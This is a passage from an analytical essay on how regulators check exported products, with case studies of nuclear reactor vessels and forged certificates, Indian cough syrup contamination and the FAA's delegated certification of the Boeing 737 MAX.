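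Areva replied that such exchanges were a normal part of certification and that nobody had questioned the reactor's safety. It still agreed to change the architecture of the systems. The British regulator later closed the issue, according to World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator*. A wider group of regulators working through the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency extended the joint position to other parts of the design. The three regulators allowed each country to choose its own backup for the safety systems as long as the result was equally safe.

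This second check was effective for several reasons. Finland and Britain had engineers who could find the flaw, and their regulators could refuse permission if Areva did not correct it. The three regulators also spoke together, which made it harder for Areva to tell one customer that another country's regulator was satisfied. The French regulator's signature made it hard to dismiss the criticism as foreign hostility to a French product.

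The French government had an obvious commercial reason to dislike the timing, but it also used the regulator's reputation to its advantage. India was considering the EPR when an Indian newspaper reported the criticism. In *French Ambassador's response to report on Areva's reactor*, Bonnafont, the French ambassador in Delhi, declined to comment on the statement and pointed out that France's regulator was fully independent. Publishing a defect can thus support the claim that the regulator is honest, and a government that has made this claim to a customer would look foolish if it then punished the regulator.

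### Russian reactors and three kinds of buyer

Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, often provides finance as well as a reactor. At the 2017 panel, Alexey Ferapontov, deputy chairman of the Russian regulator Rostechnadzor, advised newcomer countries to pay special attention to the regulator of the country supplying the reactor. He said Rostechnadzor was already helping the regulators of Bangladesh and Belarus, where Rosatom was building plants. Such help is valuable to a regulator with no experience, but if the home regulator trains the importing country's regulator and explains the design to it, the two are likely to miss the same problems.

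Rosatom's projects in Finland, Hungary and Turkey show how much safety checks depend on the importing country. The customer for Hanhikivi 1 in Finland was Fennovoima, which was 34 percent owned by Rosatom and otherwise Finnish-owned. Fennovoima applied for a construction licence in 2015. STUK, the Finnish regulator, would not finish its safety assessment without adequate design documents, and these arrived slowly, so it never had to refuse the licence. In May 2022 Fennovoima cancelled the contract because of the delays, adding that the war in Ukraine had made the risks worse, and withdrew its application. Because of the war, we can't say that the safety review alone stopped the project. But seven years after the application, Finland still had not allowed construction to start, even though Rosatom owned part of the customer.

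Hungary's government owns the company that ordered two reactors for the Paks II project. In 2014 Russia agreed to lend up to €10 billion of an estimated €12.5 billion cost, so stopping the project would have meant undoing an agreement between two governments. Hungary also had experienced people, because it had run four Soviet-designed reactors on the neighbouring site since the 1980s. Its regulator received the application for a construction licence in mid-2020. At the deadline in autumn 2021, it asked for more information instead of approving the application, and it granted the licence in August 2022. The regulator could evidently resist to some extent, but a delay of under a year does not show whether it could have refused.

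Turkey had no nuclear power plant when it signed an agreement with Russia in 2010 for four reactors at Akkuyu. Under the agreement, a company controlled by Rosatom builds, owns and operates the plant and sells the electricity. The Turkish Atomic Energy Authority, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued the licence for the first reactor in April 2018. Turkey set up a separate regulator three months later.

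Ownership gives Rosatom a reason to build a reliable plant at Akkuyu, because it earns money only if the reactors run. But ownership also removes a check that existed in Finland and the Emirates, where a separate customer had its own reasons to inspect what the seller delivered. If a weak vessel arrived at Akkuyu, Rosatom would own the company receiving it as well as supplying it. Whether the vessel was rejected would then depend almost entirely on a regulator that was still learning its job, and on the Turkish government's willingness to let that regulator delay a plant the government had promised to the public.

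### When sharing the work helps

Regulators can share work by reviewing a design together, or one can accept what another has already approved. France's regulator tried a joint review with Nuward, a small reactor that the French state-owned utility EDF was designing. From 2022 it examined the early design with the Finnish and Czech regulators, and Dutch, Polish and Swedish regulators joined a second phase. Each remained free to make its own licensing decision. When a review happens this early, nobody has yet sold the reactor or promised a delivery date, so criticism does the designer little harm. However, the design may later be dropped, and in 2024 EDF replaced the original Nuward design with a simpler one.

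Accepting another country's approval saves more time. In September 2025 the British and American governments announced an agreement under which each country's regulator could use the other's safety reviews, aiming to cut the time it takes to license a reactor from three or four years to about two. The agreement does not create a licence valid in several countries. Petteri Tiippana, the head of STUK, had told the 2017 panel that regulators were "pretty far" from that. Richard Savage, Britain's chief nuclear inspector, had said that governments would need to weigh any gain against the loss of national control over decisions, and that he would need to be convinced of a net benefit to safety.

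A rough calculation shows when such a benefit is likely. Suppose that a home regulator misses 20 percent of dangerous design faults. If an equally good importing regulator re-examines everything and makes unrelated mistakes, only 4 percent of the faults get past both. If it accepts the home review entirely, 20 percent do. If it re-examines 40 percent of the sections, as FANR planned, and the faults are spread evenly, 13.6 percent get past both. If it chooses well and those sections contain 80 percent of the faults, only 7.2 percent do. A small regulator that tried to re-examine everything with too few people might miss 40 percent of the faults itself, and then 8 percent would get past both.

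An importing regulator that accepts parts of the home regulator's review and checks the rest closely can do slightly better than one that reviews everything thinly, provided that it picks the right sections to check and doesn't make the same mistakes as the home regulator. If both regulators use a computer code with the same error, or rely on the same manufacturer's test results, repeating the review may catch nothing. The EPR review worked because engineers in different countries examined the design for themselves. Importing states also need to keep the power to act alone after approval. Foreign aviation authorities used that power when they grounded the 737 MAX before the American regulator did.

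The British–American agreement came as the NRC was losing experienced reviewers and was about to start working under 18-month deadlines. If haste led the NRC to miss a fault, a British regulator that accepted its conclusions could repeat the mistake. The British regulator could reduce that risk by checking the sections that matter most for safety and asking which NRC staff had disagreed with the result. FANR's conditions for accepting a Korean review covered documents, requirements, reasoning and changes to the plant, but not whether KINS had been free to reject the design.

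## What inspectors found at exporters, and what followed

The weak pressure vessel in the example so far resembles a real one. In late 2014 Areva told ASN, the French nuclear regulator, that steel like that in the new reactor vessel at Flamanville, in Normandy, had failed an impact test. The vessel was for Flamanville 3, France's first EPR, the reactor Areva was selling abroad. The French state controlled both Areva and its customer, the utility EDF. According to the campaign group Robin des Bois, workers had put the vessel into the reactor building in January 2014, so it was already very hard to remove when Areva reported the failed test.

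### Too much carbon in the steel

The defect was in the two domes that close the vessel at the top and bottom. Areva's forge at Le Creusot, in Burgundy, made them in 2006 and 2007 from very large steel ingots. Carbon collects in the part of an ingot that solidifies last, and a forge is supposed to cut that part away before shaping the rest. ASN's *Flamanville 3 EPR reactor pressure vessel anomaly* (2017) explains that Le Creusot did not cut away enough, which left carbon-rich steel in the centre of each dome.

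Carbon makes steel stronger when something pulls on it, but it lowers the steel's toughness, which is its ability to stop a crack from spreading. Steel is also more brittle when cold. *Analysis of the consequences of the anomaly in the Flamanville EPR reactor* (2017), by the regulator ASN and its public technical adviser, IRSN, reports that the extra carbon raised the temperature at which the steel stops being brittle by a few tens of degrees. In the feared accident, cold emergency water suddenly chills the vessel and a small crack runs through the dome. The fuel would then lose its cooling, and the EPR has no system designed to deal with a broken vessel, because its designers assumed that good manufacturing and inspection would make a break impossible.

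This type of steel normally contains 0.16 percent carbon, and the design code allows up to 0.22 percent in the finished part. The Flamanville steel reached 0.3 percent, according to FactWire's *French official documents reveal flaw in another Taishan nuclear plant component*.

Areva found the problem on a similar dome it had forged for a planned American reactor. In six impact tests, the steel absorbed 52 joules on average and 36 at the lowest, while French rules required 60. Areva might not have run the tests without regulatory pressure. ASN told a Hong Kong newspaper that the company ran them only after France tightened its rules, according to Chen in *Chinese nuclear reactors ‘did not receive latest safety tests before installation’*.

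The defect had gone unnoticed for at least seven years. ASN and IRSN concluded that a proper analysis at the time would probably have led Areva to measure the carbon on the surface and test the steel removed when it bored holes in the vessel. They added that the domes of another EPR, made in the same period by a different technique, did not have the defect.

In December 2005, before the Le Creusot forge made the domes, ASN wrote to EDF about manufacturing irregularities there and urged the utility to watch its supplier closely. Nuclear Engineering International reported that ASN released the letter more than eleven years later, after a radio programme about the forge. ASN was right to warn EDF, but it left the checking to the utility, which did not find the excess carbon in the domes.

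### Why ASN accepted the vessel

Cutting samples from the middle of the Flamanville domes would have ruined them, so Areva cut up three other domes from the same forge, two meant for the American project and one for Hinkley Point in Britain. It had to show that these were similar enough to the Flamanville domes for the test results to apply. Laboratories outside the Areva group did most of the tests, and ASN appointed other organisations to observe them.

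A dome can break suddenly only if it has a harmful crack, steel that is not tough enough and a large enough stress, all at once. Inspectors had found no cracks, so Areva assumed one as large as their instruments could have missed. It then calculated a reserve factor:

reserve factor = toughness / (safety factor × stress)

A reserve factor above 1 passes. Suppose, in made-up units, that the toughness is 180, the stress is 60 and the safety factor is 2. The reserve factor is then 180 / (60 × 2) = 1.5. If extra carbon cuts the toughness by a fifth, the reserve factor falls to 1.2, which still passes but leaves much less room for error in the crack size or the stress. In the real analysis, all the reserve factors stayed above 1, though ASN said that the carbon reduced them significantly. IRSN did its own calculations and did not dispute Areva's results.

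In its formal opinion of October 10, 2017, ASN (2017) said that Areva had failed to meet the legal requirement to show that its manufacturing method could control such defects. It nevertheless judged the steel tough enough for the vessel to go into service, on two main conditions. EDF had to inspect the bottom dome regularly for new cracks and stop using the vessel head, which contains the top dome, after December 31, 2024.

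ASN treated the two domes differently because of access. Inspectors can reach the bottom dome by adapting existing machines. More than a hundred tubes for control rods and instruments pass through the head, and Areva's own simulation suggested that an ultrasonic inspection would cover only about half the places where one kind of crack might form. Areva had argued that neither dome needed inspecting in service. ASN and IRSN rejected this, pointing out that inspections and leak checks at French plants had often found kinds of cracking that nobody had predicted.

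### What happened to the vessel head

ASN authorised the vessel on October 9, 2018, when EDF expected to start the reactor a year later. The start was then delayed to 2024, only months before the deadline for replacing the vessel head. Framatome, the successor to Areva's reactor business, asked for more time, and in May 2023 ASN moved the deadline to the reactor's first complete inspection outage.

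ASN's *Décision n° 2023-DC-0760 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 16 mai 2023* (2023) gives the reasons. The head would be in use for about 18 months, down from the roughly four years ASN had accepted in 2018. A separate shutdown to replace it would interrupt the start-up tests and expose workers to more radiation. Replacing the head before the reactor started would avoid radioactive waste and some radiation exposure but delay the start by about a year. ASN (2023) added that EDF would have to reconsider this option if the project was significantly delayed again.

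EDF loaded fuel in May 2024 with the old head in place and reached full power in December 2025. ASNR, which France created by merging ASN and IRSN, authorised the replacement on April 22, 2026, in its *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2026-025339* (2026). According to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie*, EDF planned to shut the reactor down on September 26 for 350 days and fit the new head during that time. By then the defective head had stayed in service almost 21 months past its original deadline and about 28 months after fuel loading. That is longer than ASN estimated in 2023, but well short of the four years in its original reasoning.

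### Engineering judgement or a project too far along to stop?

Greenpeace (2016) published a review arguing that the vessel did not meet its design basis and was therefore unfit for service. ASN agreed that the vessel broke a requirement. But French law lets the regulator authorise such equipment if the manufacturer faces a particular difficulty and can show that the risks are adequately controlled. The dispute is about whether ASN should have made the exception.

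Areva tested far more steel than it would have for a normal vessel, mostly in laboratories it did not own, and IRSN checked the calculations. ASN published the technical report with its draft opinion, and the public consultation drew more than 13,000 comments, according to ASN (2017). ASN also imposed inspections that Areva did not want. Robin des Bois objects, correctly, that nobody fully mapped the carbon in the vessel. The measurements on the Flamanville domes covered only their surfaces, and the estimates of carbon deeper down came from the three domes that Areva cut up.

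The case for suspicion begins with the consequences of refusal. Areva estimated that replacing the bottom dome would take 86 months, because workers would have to demolish part of the structure around the vessel, cut it free from the cooling pipes, send it back to the factory and then rebuild everything. The French state's rescue of Areva also partly depended on ASN's answer to this technical question. In January 2017 the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1021* (2017) made approval of French aid to the company conditional on ASN not finding the vessel parts unfit for use, or else on a separate decision by EDF.

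ASN's tougher line on the head fits both explanations, so it does not establish ASN's independence. The dome that inspectors could not check properly was also the one EDF could replace without taking the reactor apart. If inspectors had been unable to reach the bottom dome instead, ASN would have had to choose between its own reasoning and the survival of the project, and we would know much more about its independence.

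If somebody had measured the carbon in 2007, Areva would almost certainly have changed its method and forged new domes, since ASN and IRSN say that a correct qualification process would have let it do so. Instead, ASN accepted domes in 2017 that Areva should have scrapped ten years earlier. That decision may still have been sound, and IRSN's calculations are the best reason to think it was. But the late discovery clearly lowered the standard the vessel had to meet, and in 2023 ASN openly counted a year's delay as a reason to let the reactor start with the old head.

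### Falsified records at Le Creusot

The carbon problem led ASN to have Areva review the quality of the forge's past work. The review Areva submitted in October 2015 went back only to 2010. ASN (2016) considered it relatively superficial and told the company to go back to at least 2004. In April 2016 Areva reported irregularities in the files of about 400 parts made since 1965, roughly 50 of which seemed to be in use at French nuclear plants. Some files contained inconsistencies, and in others somebody had changed or left out test results or manufacturing details. ASN, its predecessors and all the forge's customers had missed the oldest irregularities for about half a century.

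ASN's *Areva NP’s Creusot Forge Plant* listed 87 irregularities in working French reactors, 20 in equipment for Flamanville, one in a steam generator awaiting installation and four in containers for transporting radioactive material. ASN gave priority to the 23 cases that seemed most serious and found 21 of them harmless. It was still examining a steam generator at Bugey 4, and it had suspended the test certificate for another at Fessenheim 2, so EDF had to keep that reactor shut.

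EDF also looked for excess carbon elsewhere and found it in steam generators at 18 reactors, some with parts from Le Creusot and others from a Japanese forge. ASN reported that five reactors had to shut down for the checks and that EDF changed how it ran all 18. In its *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (September 2017), ASN made the restart of EDF's reactors depend on the results of the file reviews.

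These orders are stronger evidence of ASN's independence than the vessel decision, because they made a state-controlled utility lose a lot of electricity output. Areva also faced consequences. Its forge stopped commercial production in late 2016 and needed to satisfy ASN before it could again make parts for French plants, and the Paris prosecutor opened an investigation. In January 2018 ASN's president, Pierre-Franck Chevet, described the carbon problem as "now behind us" (Dalton, 2018, *Le Creusot Forge Problems ‘Are Now Behind Us’, Says French Regulator*).

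### Parts from the same forge abroad

Areva had also sold two EPRs to China, at Taishan in Guangdong. ASN told the plant about the carbon in April 2015, the month it announced the defect in France and some months after Areva had told ASN. According to FactWire, China's nuclear regulator confirmed that Le Creusot had made the upper and lower heads of both Taishan vessels. ASN said the tests that exposed the French defect had not been done for the Taishan vessels, and the South China Morning Post reported ASN's view that nobody knew whether those vessels had the same problem.

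The customer received a prompt warning but no answer. ASN had no authority to order tests at Taishan, and the inspections and time limit it imposed at Flamanville applied only to EDF. Nuclear Engineering International says that China's regulator halted work at Taishan for tests whenever European regulators exposed a defect. The two reactors entered service in 2018 and 2019, years before Flamanville. People living nearby have had much less information than people in Normandy, who could read a report of about 180 pages on their vessel and comment on it before ASN decided.

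Other importing states had more ways of checking. In late 2016, inspectors from the American, British, Canadian, Chinese and Finnish regulators joined an ASN-led visit to the forge, described in ASN's *Multinational inspection of AREVA NP in its Creusot Forge plant*. They examined how Areva was reviewing its old files and whether the plant had really changed. In the United States, campaigners petitioned the NRC to suspend more than a dozen reactors with parts from Le Creusot until the parts had been tested. De Clercq reported that the NRC had already joined French and other foreign regulators in saying the irregular documents posed no safety risk.

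### Forged certificates in South Korea

On November 5, 2012, the South Korean government announced that eight companies had used 60 forged certificates to sell 7,682 parts to Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-controlled company that runs the country's reactors. The parts were mostly ordinary items such as fuses, switches and cooling fans. The certificates were supposed to show that an outside body had checked them to nuclear standards. The oldest deliveries dated from 2003, so the forgeries had gone unnoticed for up to nine years before an outsider tipped off KHNP. The minister who made the announcement was responsible for promoting nuclear power and its exports.

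Nearly all the suspect parts were at Yonggwang, where KHNP shut two reactors and replaced the parts. They were cheap, and many probably worked, but without a genuine certificate nobody could be sure they would work in an accident.

In May 2013, an anonymous tip to the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, the Korean regulator, exposed a more dangerous forgery. Cables that carry signals to safety equipment must keep working in the heat and steam of a serious accident. Samples had failed the test for this, and the testing company changed the results. An engineering company belonging to KEPCO, KHNP's parent, was supposed to verify the test reports and had approved them. Every organisation that saw the results before the regulator did wanted either to sell the cables or to see the reactors finished.

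The commission ordered two reactors to shut down and barred a third from restarting and a fourth from opening until KHNP had replaced the cables. About ten of the country's 23 reactors were then out of service for various reasons, and that August the government had to turn off the air conditioning in public buildings. The three finished reactors did not restart until January 2014. The regulator had relied on false documents for years, but it gave orders that were highly inconvenient for the government once it learned of the fraud.

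By October 2013 prosecutors had charged about 100 people. MIT Technology Review later counted 68 people sentenced to a combined 253 years in prison. They included a former president of KHNP and an aide to Lee Myung-bak, the South Korean president who had secured the reactor sale to the Emirates. The aide had taken a bribe from the KHNP president for favourable treatment.

The Emirati regulator, relying partly on Korean reviews, had allowed construction at Barakah to begin four months before the first announcement. A design review cannot reveal a forged test certificate for a cable. The scandal's clearest effect on the Emirates was the delay at the reference plant, Shin Kori 3. MIT Technology Review reported that some faulty parts had reached Barakah, and quoted an adviser there as saying that the Emiratis had lost faith in the Korean supply chain. KEPCO kept the contract and completed all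 four reactors.

### Indian cough syrup

India has thousands of medicine makers, most of them private. The government promotes their products as those of the "pharmacy of the world", and the Commerce Ministry set up a council, Pharmexcil, to help them sell abroad. State governments license most factories, while a national regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, is part of the Health Ministry. The authorities closed this small company's factory but defended its product, even though the company has far less political weight than Areva or KEPCO.

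In the summer of 2022, doctors in The Gambia noticed that young children were dying of sudden kidney failure. The country had no laboratory that could test medicines, so it had to send samples abroad. On October 5 the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that four syrups made by Maiden Pharmaceuticals, in the Indian state of Haryana, contained unacceptable amounts of diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol. These toxic industrial liquids can get into syrup when a manufacturer uses contaminated or falsely labelled solvent. Gambian officials linked the syrups to about 70 deaths. The Gambia learned of the defect from its own hospitals, months before India's regulator said anything.

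Maiden was licensed to make the four syrups for export only. When the warning came, India's Health Ministry said that importing countries usually test such products themselves. This makes the importing state responsible for checking, as the Convention on Nuclear Safety does. But The Gambia was even less able to do so than the Philippines had been in 1980.

Haryana stopped production at the factory in October 2022, after inspectors found a series of violations. But that December, the head of the national regulator wrote to the WHO that an Indian government laboratory had tested samples from the same batches and found neither poison. The regulator also complained that the WHO had drawn the link too early and damaged the reputation of Indian medicines. The WHO stood by its results.

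The two sets of tests do not strictly contradict each other, because the WHO's laboratories tested syrup collected in The Gambia, while the Indian laboratory tested samples kept at the factory. The syrup in The Gambia is what matters in explaining the children's deaths. Investigators from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, working with Gambian officials, also concluded that contaminated imported medicine had very probably caused the illness. The evidence that the syrup was contaminated is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it was safe. The safety regulator's letter about the poisoned children also discussed India's commercial reputation, which is hard to explain unless the regulator's head felt responsible for that as well.

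In February 2023 an Indian court sentenced two Maiden executives to prison over substandard medicine that the company had exported to Vietnam about a decade earlier, and the company had kept exporting in the meantime.

A second group of deaths weakened the government's position. In December 2022 Uzbekistan blamed a syrup from another Indian company, Marion Biotech, for killing children, and this time tests in India found contaminated samples. Indian authorities cancelled the company's licence. An Uzbek court later convicted 23 people over 68 deaths, including an Indian executive of the firm that imported the syrup.

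From June 1, 2023, India required a government-approved laboratory to test every batch of cough syrup before export. By that October, officials had 2,104 results, of which 128, or about 6 percent, were failures. These came from 54 manufacturers and included syrups with the wrong strength as well as contaminated ones. It is unclear how many would have harmed anyone, but before June 2023 nothing would have stopped those batches at the border. Separately, from July 2023, The Gambia had a private laboratory company test medicines in India before shipment.

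The export rule did not cover syrup sold in India. In September and October 2025, more than 20 children died there, most of them in Madhya Pradesh, after taking a cough syrup called Coldrif. A state laboratory found that it was 48.6 percent diethylene glycol, against a safety limit of about 0.1 percent. Police arrested the owner of the company that made it. India told the WHO that none of the syrup had been exported, and the WHO pointed to the gap in testing for the domestic market. Unusually, India was protecting foreigners better than its own citizens, probably because foreign governments and the WHO had made the exported syrups an international embarrassment.

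The deaths badly hurt Maiden and Marion, but hurt Indian exporters as a group much less. India's exports of medicines rose from about $25 billion in the year to March 2023 to about $28 billion the following year. They might have risen faster without the scandal, but the increase suggests that fear of losing sales gives the many other manufacturers only a weak reason to be careful. Unlike a customer who buys a reactor, a family buying cough syrup may never have heard of the manufacturer.

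### Detecting a defect and stopping a product

The home regulators were much better at acting on safety problems than at finding them. ASN kept Fessenheim 2 shut, and the Korean commission closed reactors during a power shortage. But Areva's own test found the excess carbon, informants exposed the Korean forgeries, and Gambian doctors noticed the poisoned children. Regulators in France and Korea had mostly been checking documents, which a dishonest supplier can falsify. ASN's second review of the Le Creusot files was the main case of a regulator finding problems itself, but ASN did it only because the carbon had already destroyed its trust in the forge.

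More independence from ministers would not have helped much, because a commissioner whom nobody can dismiss still receives the same forged certificates. Regulators find more when they take their own samples, send them to laboratories that the supplier does not choose, and give employees a safe way to report fraud. India's export tests found 128 failures within months, even though the regulator was no more independent than before.

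The record also probably makes regulators look better at stopping reactors than they are. These cases are known because the defects became public, which makes it much harder for a government to keep a reactor running. If a regulator quietly drops a concern under pressure, the case may never become public. Most of the strong orders also concerned products used in the regulator's own country. ASN could shut a French reactor over a part from Le Creusot, but it could only pass on information about the same forge's parts at Taishan, in China.

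Slow detection makes stopping harder, too, because by 2017 a new bottom dome meant taking apart part of a nearly finished power station.

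## Aircraft checks delegated to the manufacturer

At Le Creusot and in South Korea, regulators relied on documents that suppliers had prepared. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets a manufacturer's own employees approve much of the work on its behalf, a practice called delegated certification. This affects exports as much as domestic sales, because the FAA approves the design of an American airliner wherever the aircraft will fly, and foreign authorities usually build on that approval. The FAA therefore has the authority over exported aircraft that the NRC declined to use over exported reactors. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that this authority may achieve little when the company does most of the checking.

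### Inspectors on the company's payroll

The fullest public account of the FAA's delegation to Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Under a system the FAA created in 2005, a company such as Boeing runs a unit of employees who act as the FAA's representatives. They review designs and test results and decide whether parts of an aircraft meet the rules. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 of these representatives, and appointed them with little involvement from the FAA.

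Under the older system, the FAA appointed each representative individually, and each dealt regularly with an FAA contact. The new system put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

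The FAA delegates because it has too few people to do the work itself and because the manufacturer knows its product best. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a defence of the practice on the travel blog View from the Wing, reports roughly 400 certification engineers at the FAA and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. The FAA also had some grounds for confidence, since American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018.

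The FAA is supposed to keep the novel and safety-critical items for itself, review the representatives' work according to risk, and issue the type certificate, which approves the design. But its share of the work on the MAX shrank as it delegated more certification tasks to Boeing, from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 24 engineers, only six of them senior, and each engineer had to oversee about 60 representatives.

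### How MCAS passed through the system

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it harder to handle in some extreme manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

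Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speeds, in conditions that airline passengers would hardly ever experience, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled badly at lower speeds when it was close to stalling. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If the sensor kept giving a false reading, MCAS could keep repeating the movement.

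Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the MCAS software, because it wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and training. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing approved the plan. On March 30, 2016, about three hours after managers met to approve a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave the software out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did.

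Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA about the expanded version, and the FAA's test pilots knew about it. But the pilots did not tell the FAA staff who oversaw Boeing or those who set training requirements, and both groups learned of the change only after the first crash. Poor communication inside the FAA was therefore part of the problem.

Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS mattered most. Under American certification guidance, a failure is "catastrophic" if it would be expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft, and no single broken part should be able to cause such a failure. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation no worse than "hazardous", one level lower, so it did not require a second sensor. In choosing that rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds.

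Boeing already had evidence against that assumption. In a simulator session in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. An engineer asked colleagues whether to raise the rating, since some airline pilots might also be slow. Boeing left the rating unchanged and recorded the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four of the FAA's representatives worked on these documents or received copies. No rule specifically required them to tell the FAA about the result, and the committee found no sign that any of them did.

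In December 2015 a representative asked whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight, the same engineer raised the problem of repeated activation. Colleagues concluded that pilots could cope and that there was "no real requirement violation", and the FAA heard about neither concern. People legally acting for the regulator had thus noticed most of what later went wrong, but they worked for the manufacturer and in effect had no duty to report it to anyone outside the company.

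The FAA had kept the right to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017, then certified the aircraft on March 8. An international panel that the FAA later commissioned thought that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have discovered that it could overpower the pilots' controls. But keeping approval of the two assessments might not have been enough, because Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents to describe the redesign.

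### Two crashes and a late grounding

On October 29, 2018, a false sensor reading on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS soon after take-off from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots faced several alarms, a combination that Boeing had not tested. All 189 people on board died. The FAA sent airlines emergency instructions for pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In a risk analysis that December, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime.

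The fix was not ready on March 10, 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA told foreign authorities that it had no data from which to draw conclusions or take action. By the end of March 12, regulators in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere had also grounded the MAX, but that evening the FAA said its review showed "no systemic performance issues" and gave it no basis to order a grounding. Canada grounded the aircraft on March 13, and the United States, among the last to act, followed a few hours later. The FAA said new satellite data and evidence from the crash site had linked the two accidents.

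The FAA's December estimate should have made a second crash in five months look like more than bad luck. A regulator should have evidence before it grounds an aircraft, but by waiting for proof that the crashes were linked, the FAA left passengers to bear the risk that they were. Foreign airlines operated 313 of the 387 aircraft, so most of that risk fell outside the United States until other regulators acted. The foreign authorities that moved first knew little more than the FAA did. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and may have enjoyed embarrassing Boeing, but Australia, Britain and Singapore had no such dispute.

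The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. An unfinished FAA review from February 2019 found no rule violations in Boeing's work on MCAS. These findings strengthen the case against the process, because an aircraft could pass it while the regulator misunderstood a system that could crash it.

### What the 1996 reform left unchanged

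The FAA, too, had a dual mandate for decades, to promote air commerce and to keep it safe. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people, Congress removed the duty to promote air commerce and made safety the highest priority. It kept a provision that the FAA encourage "the development of civil aeronautics". The FAA set up the new delegation system nine years after the reform and certified the MAX more than twenty years after it.

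Congress kept pressing for quicker approvals. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry on problems in certification, and the FAA responded partly by expanding delegation. A later reorganisation aimed to make decisions faster and more predictable, goals that are easier to measure than the number of accidents prevented.

FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own specialists. On the MAX, they accepted a rudder cable that fragments from an exploding engine could cut, although 13 technical experts, four managers and a pilot had recommended otherwise. Managers are entitled to overrule experts, who can be too cautious, but the committee complained that they never gave a persuasive answer to the objections about the cable. On the 787, Boeing stopped fitting some of the copper foil that protected the fuel tanks from lightning. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on February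 22, 2019, but after Boeing appealed, managers reversed the decision within a week.

In an FAA survey a few months later, 56 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

### Taking back the work, then returning it

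In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It gave the FAA a say in whom manufacturers of large airliners choose as representatives, banned companies from interfering with those representatives, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It also addressed the four-second assumption by requiring the FAA to check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates approval of critical design features.

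The FAA has since kept more of the design checks in-house. In August 2026 it approved a smaller version of the aircraft, the MAX 7, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, and had required changes to the software, the pilot alerts and the engine anti-ice system. It certified the larger MAX 10 that October (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

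The FAA also took back the last check on each finished aircraft, the airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. It stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Boeing workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The FAA had been issuing every MAX certificate itself for four years, but that was not enough to catch a fault hidden behind a cabin wall.

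The FAA then limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. The limit gave Boeing a strong financial reason to improve its factories, and it affected both foreign and domestic customers. In October 2025 the FAA raised it to 42.

By then the FAA had also begun to return to Boeing the authority to issue certificates. According to View from the Wing, FAA officials had first tried this in August 2023, but the inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. The second attempt was better supported. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) said that eight months of data showed comparable production quality whoever issued them, and it let Boeing issue all of them from July 20, 2026.

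Alternating weeks is a sensible way to compare FAA and Boeing inspectors, because both see aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs. Similar results could also mean that both groups miss the same faults, as the door plug suggests. The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production, when missing bolts would be easier to see.

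### How much did exports have to do with it?

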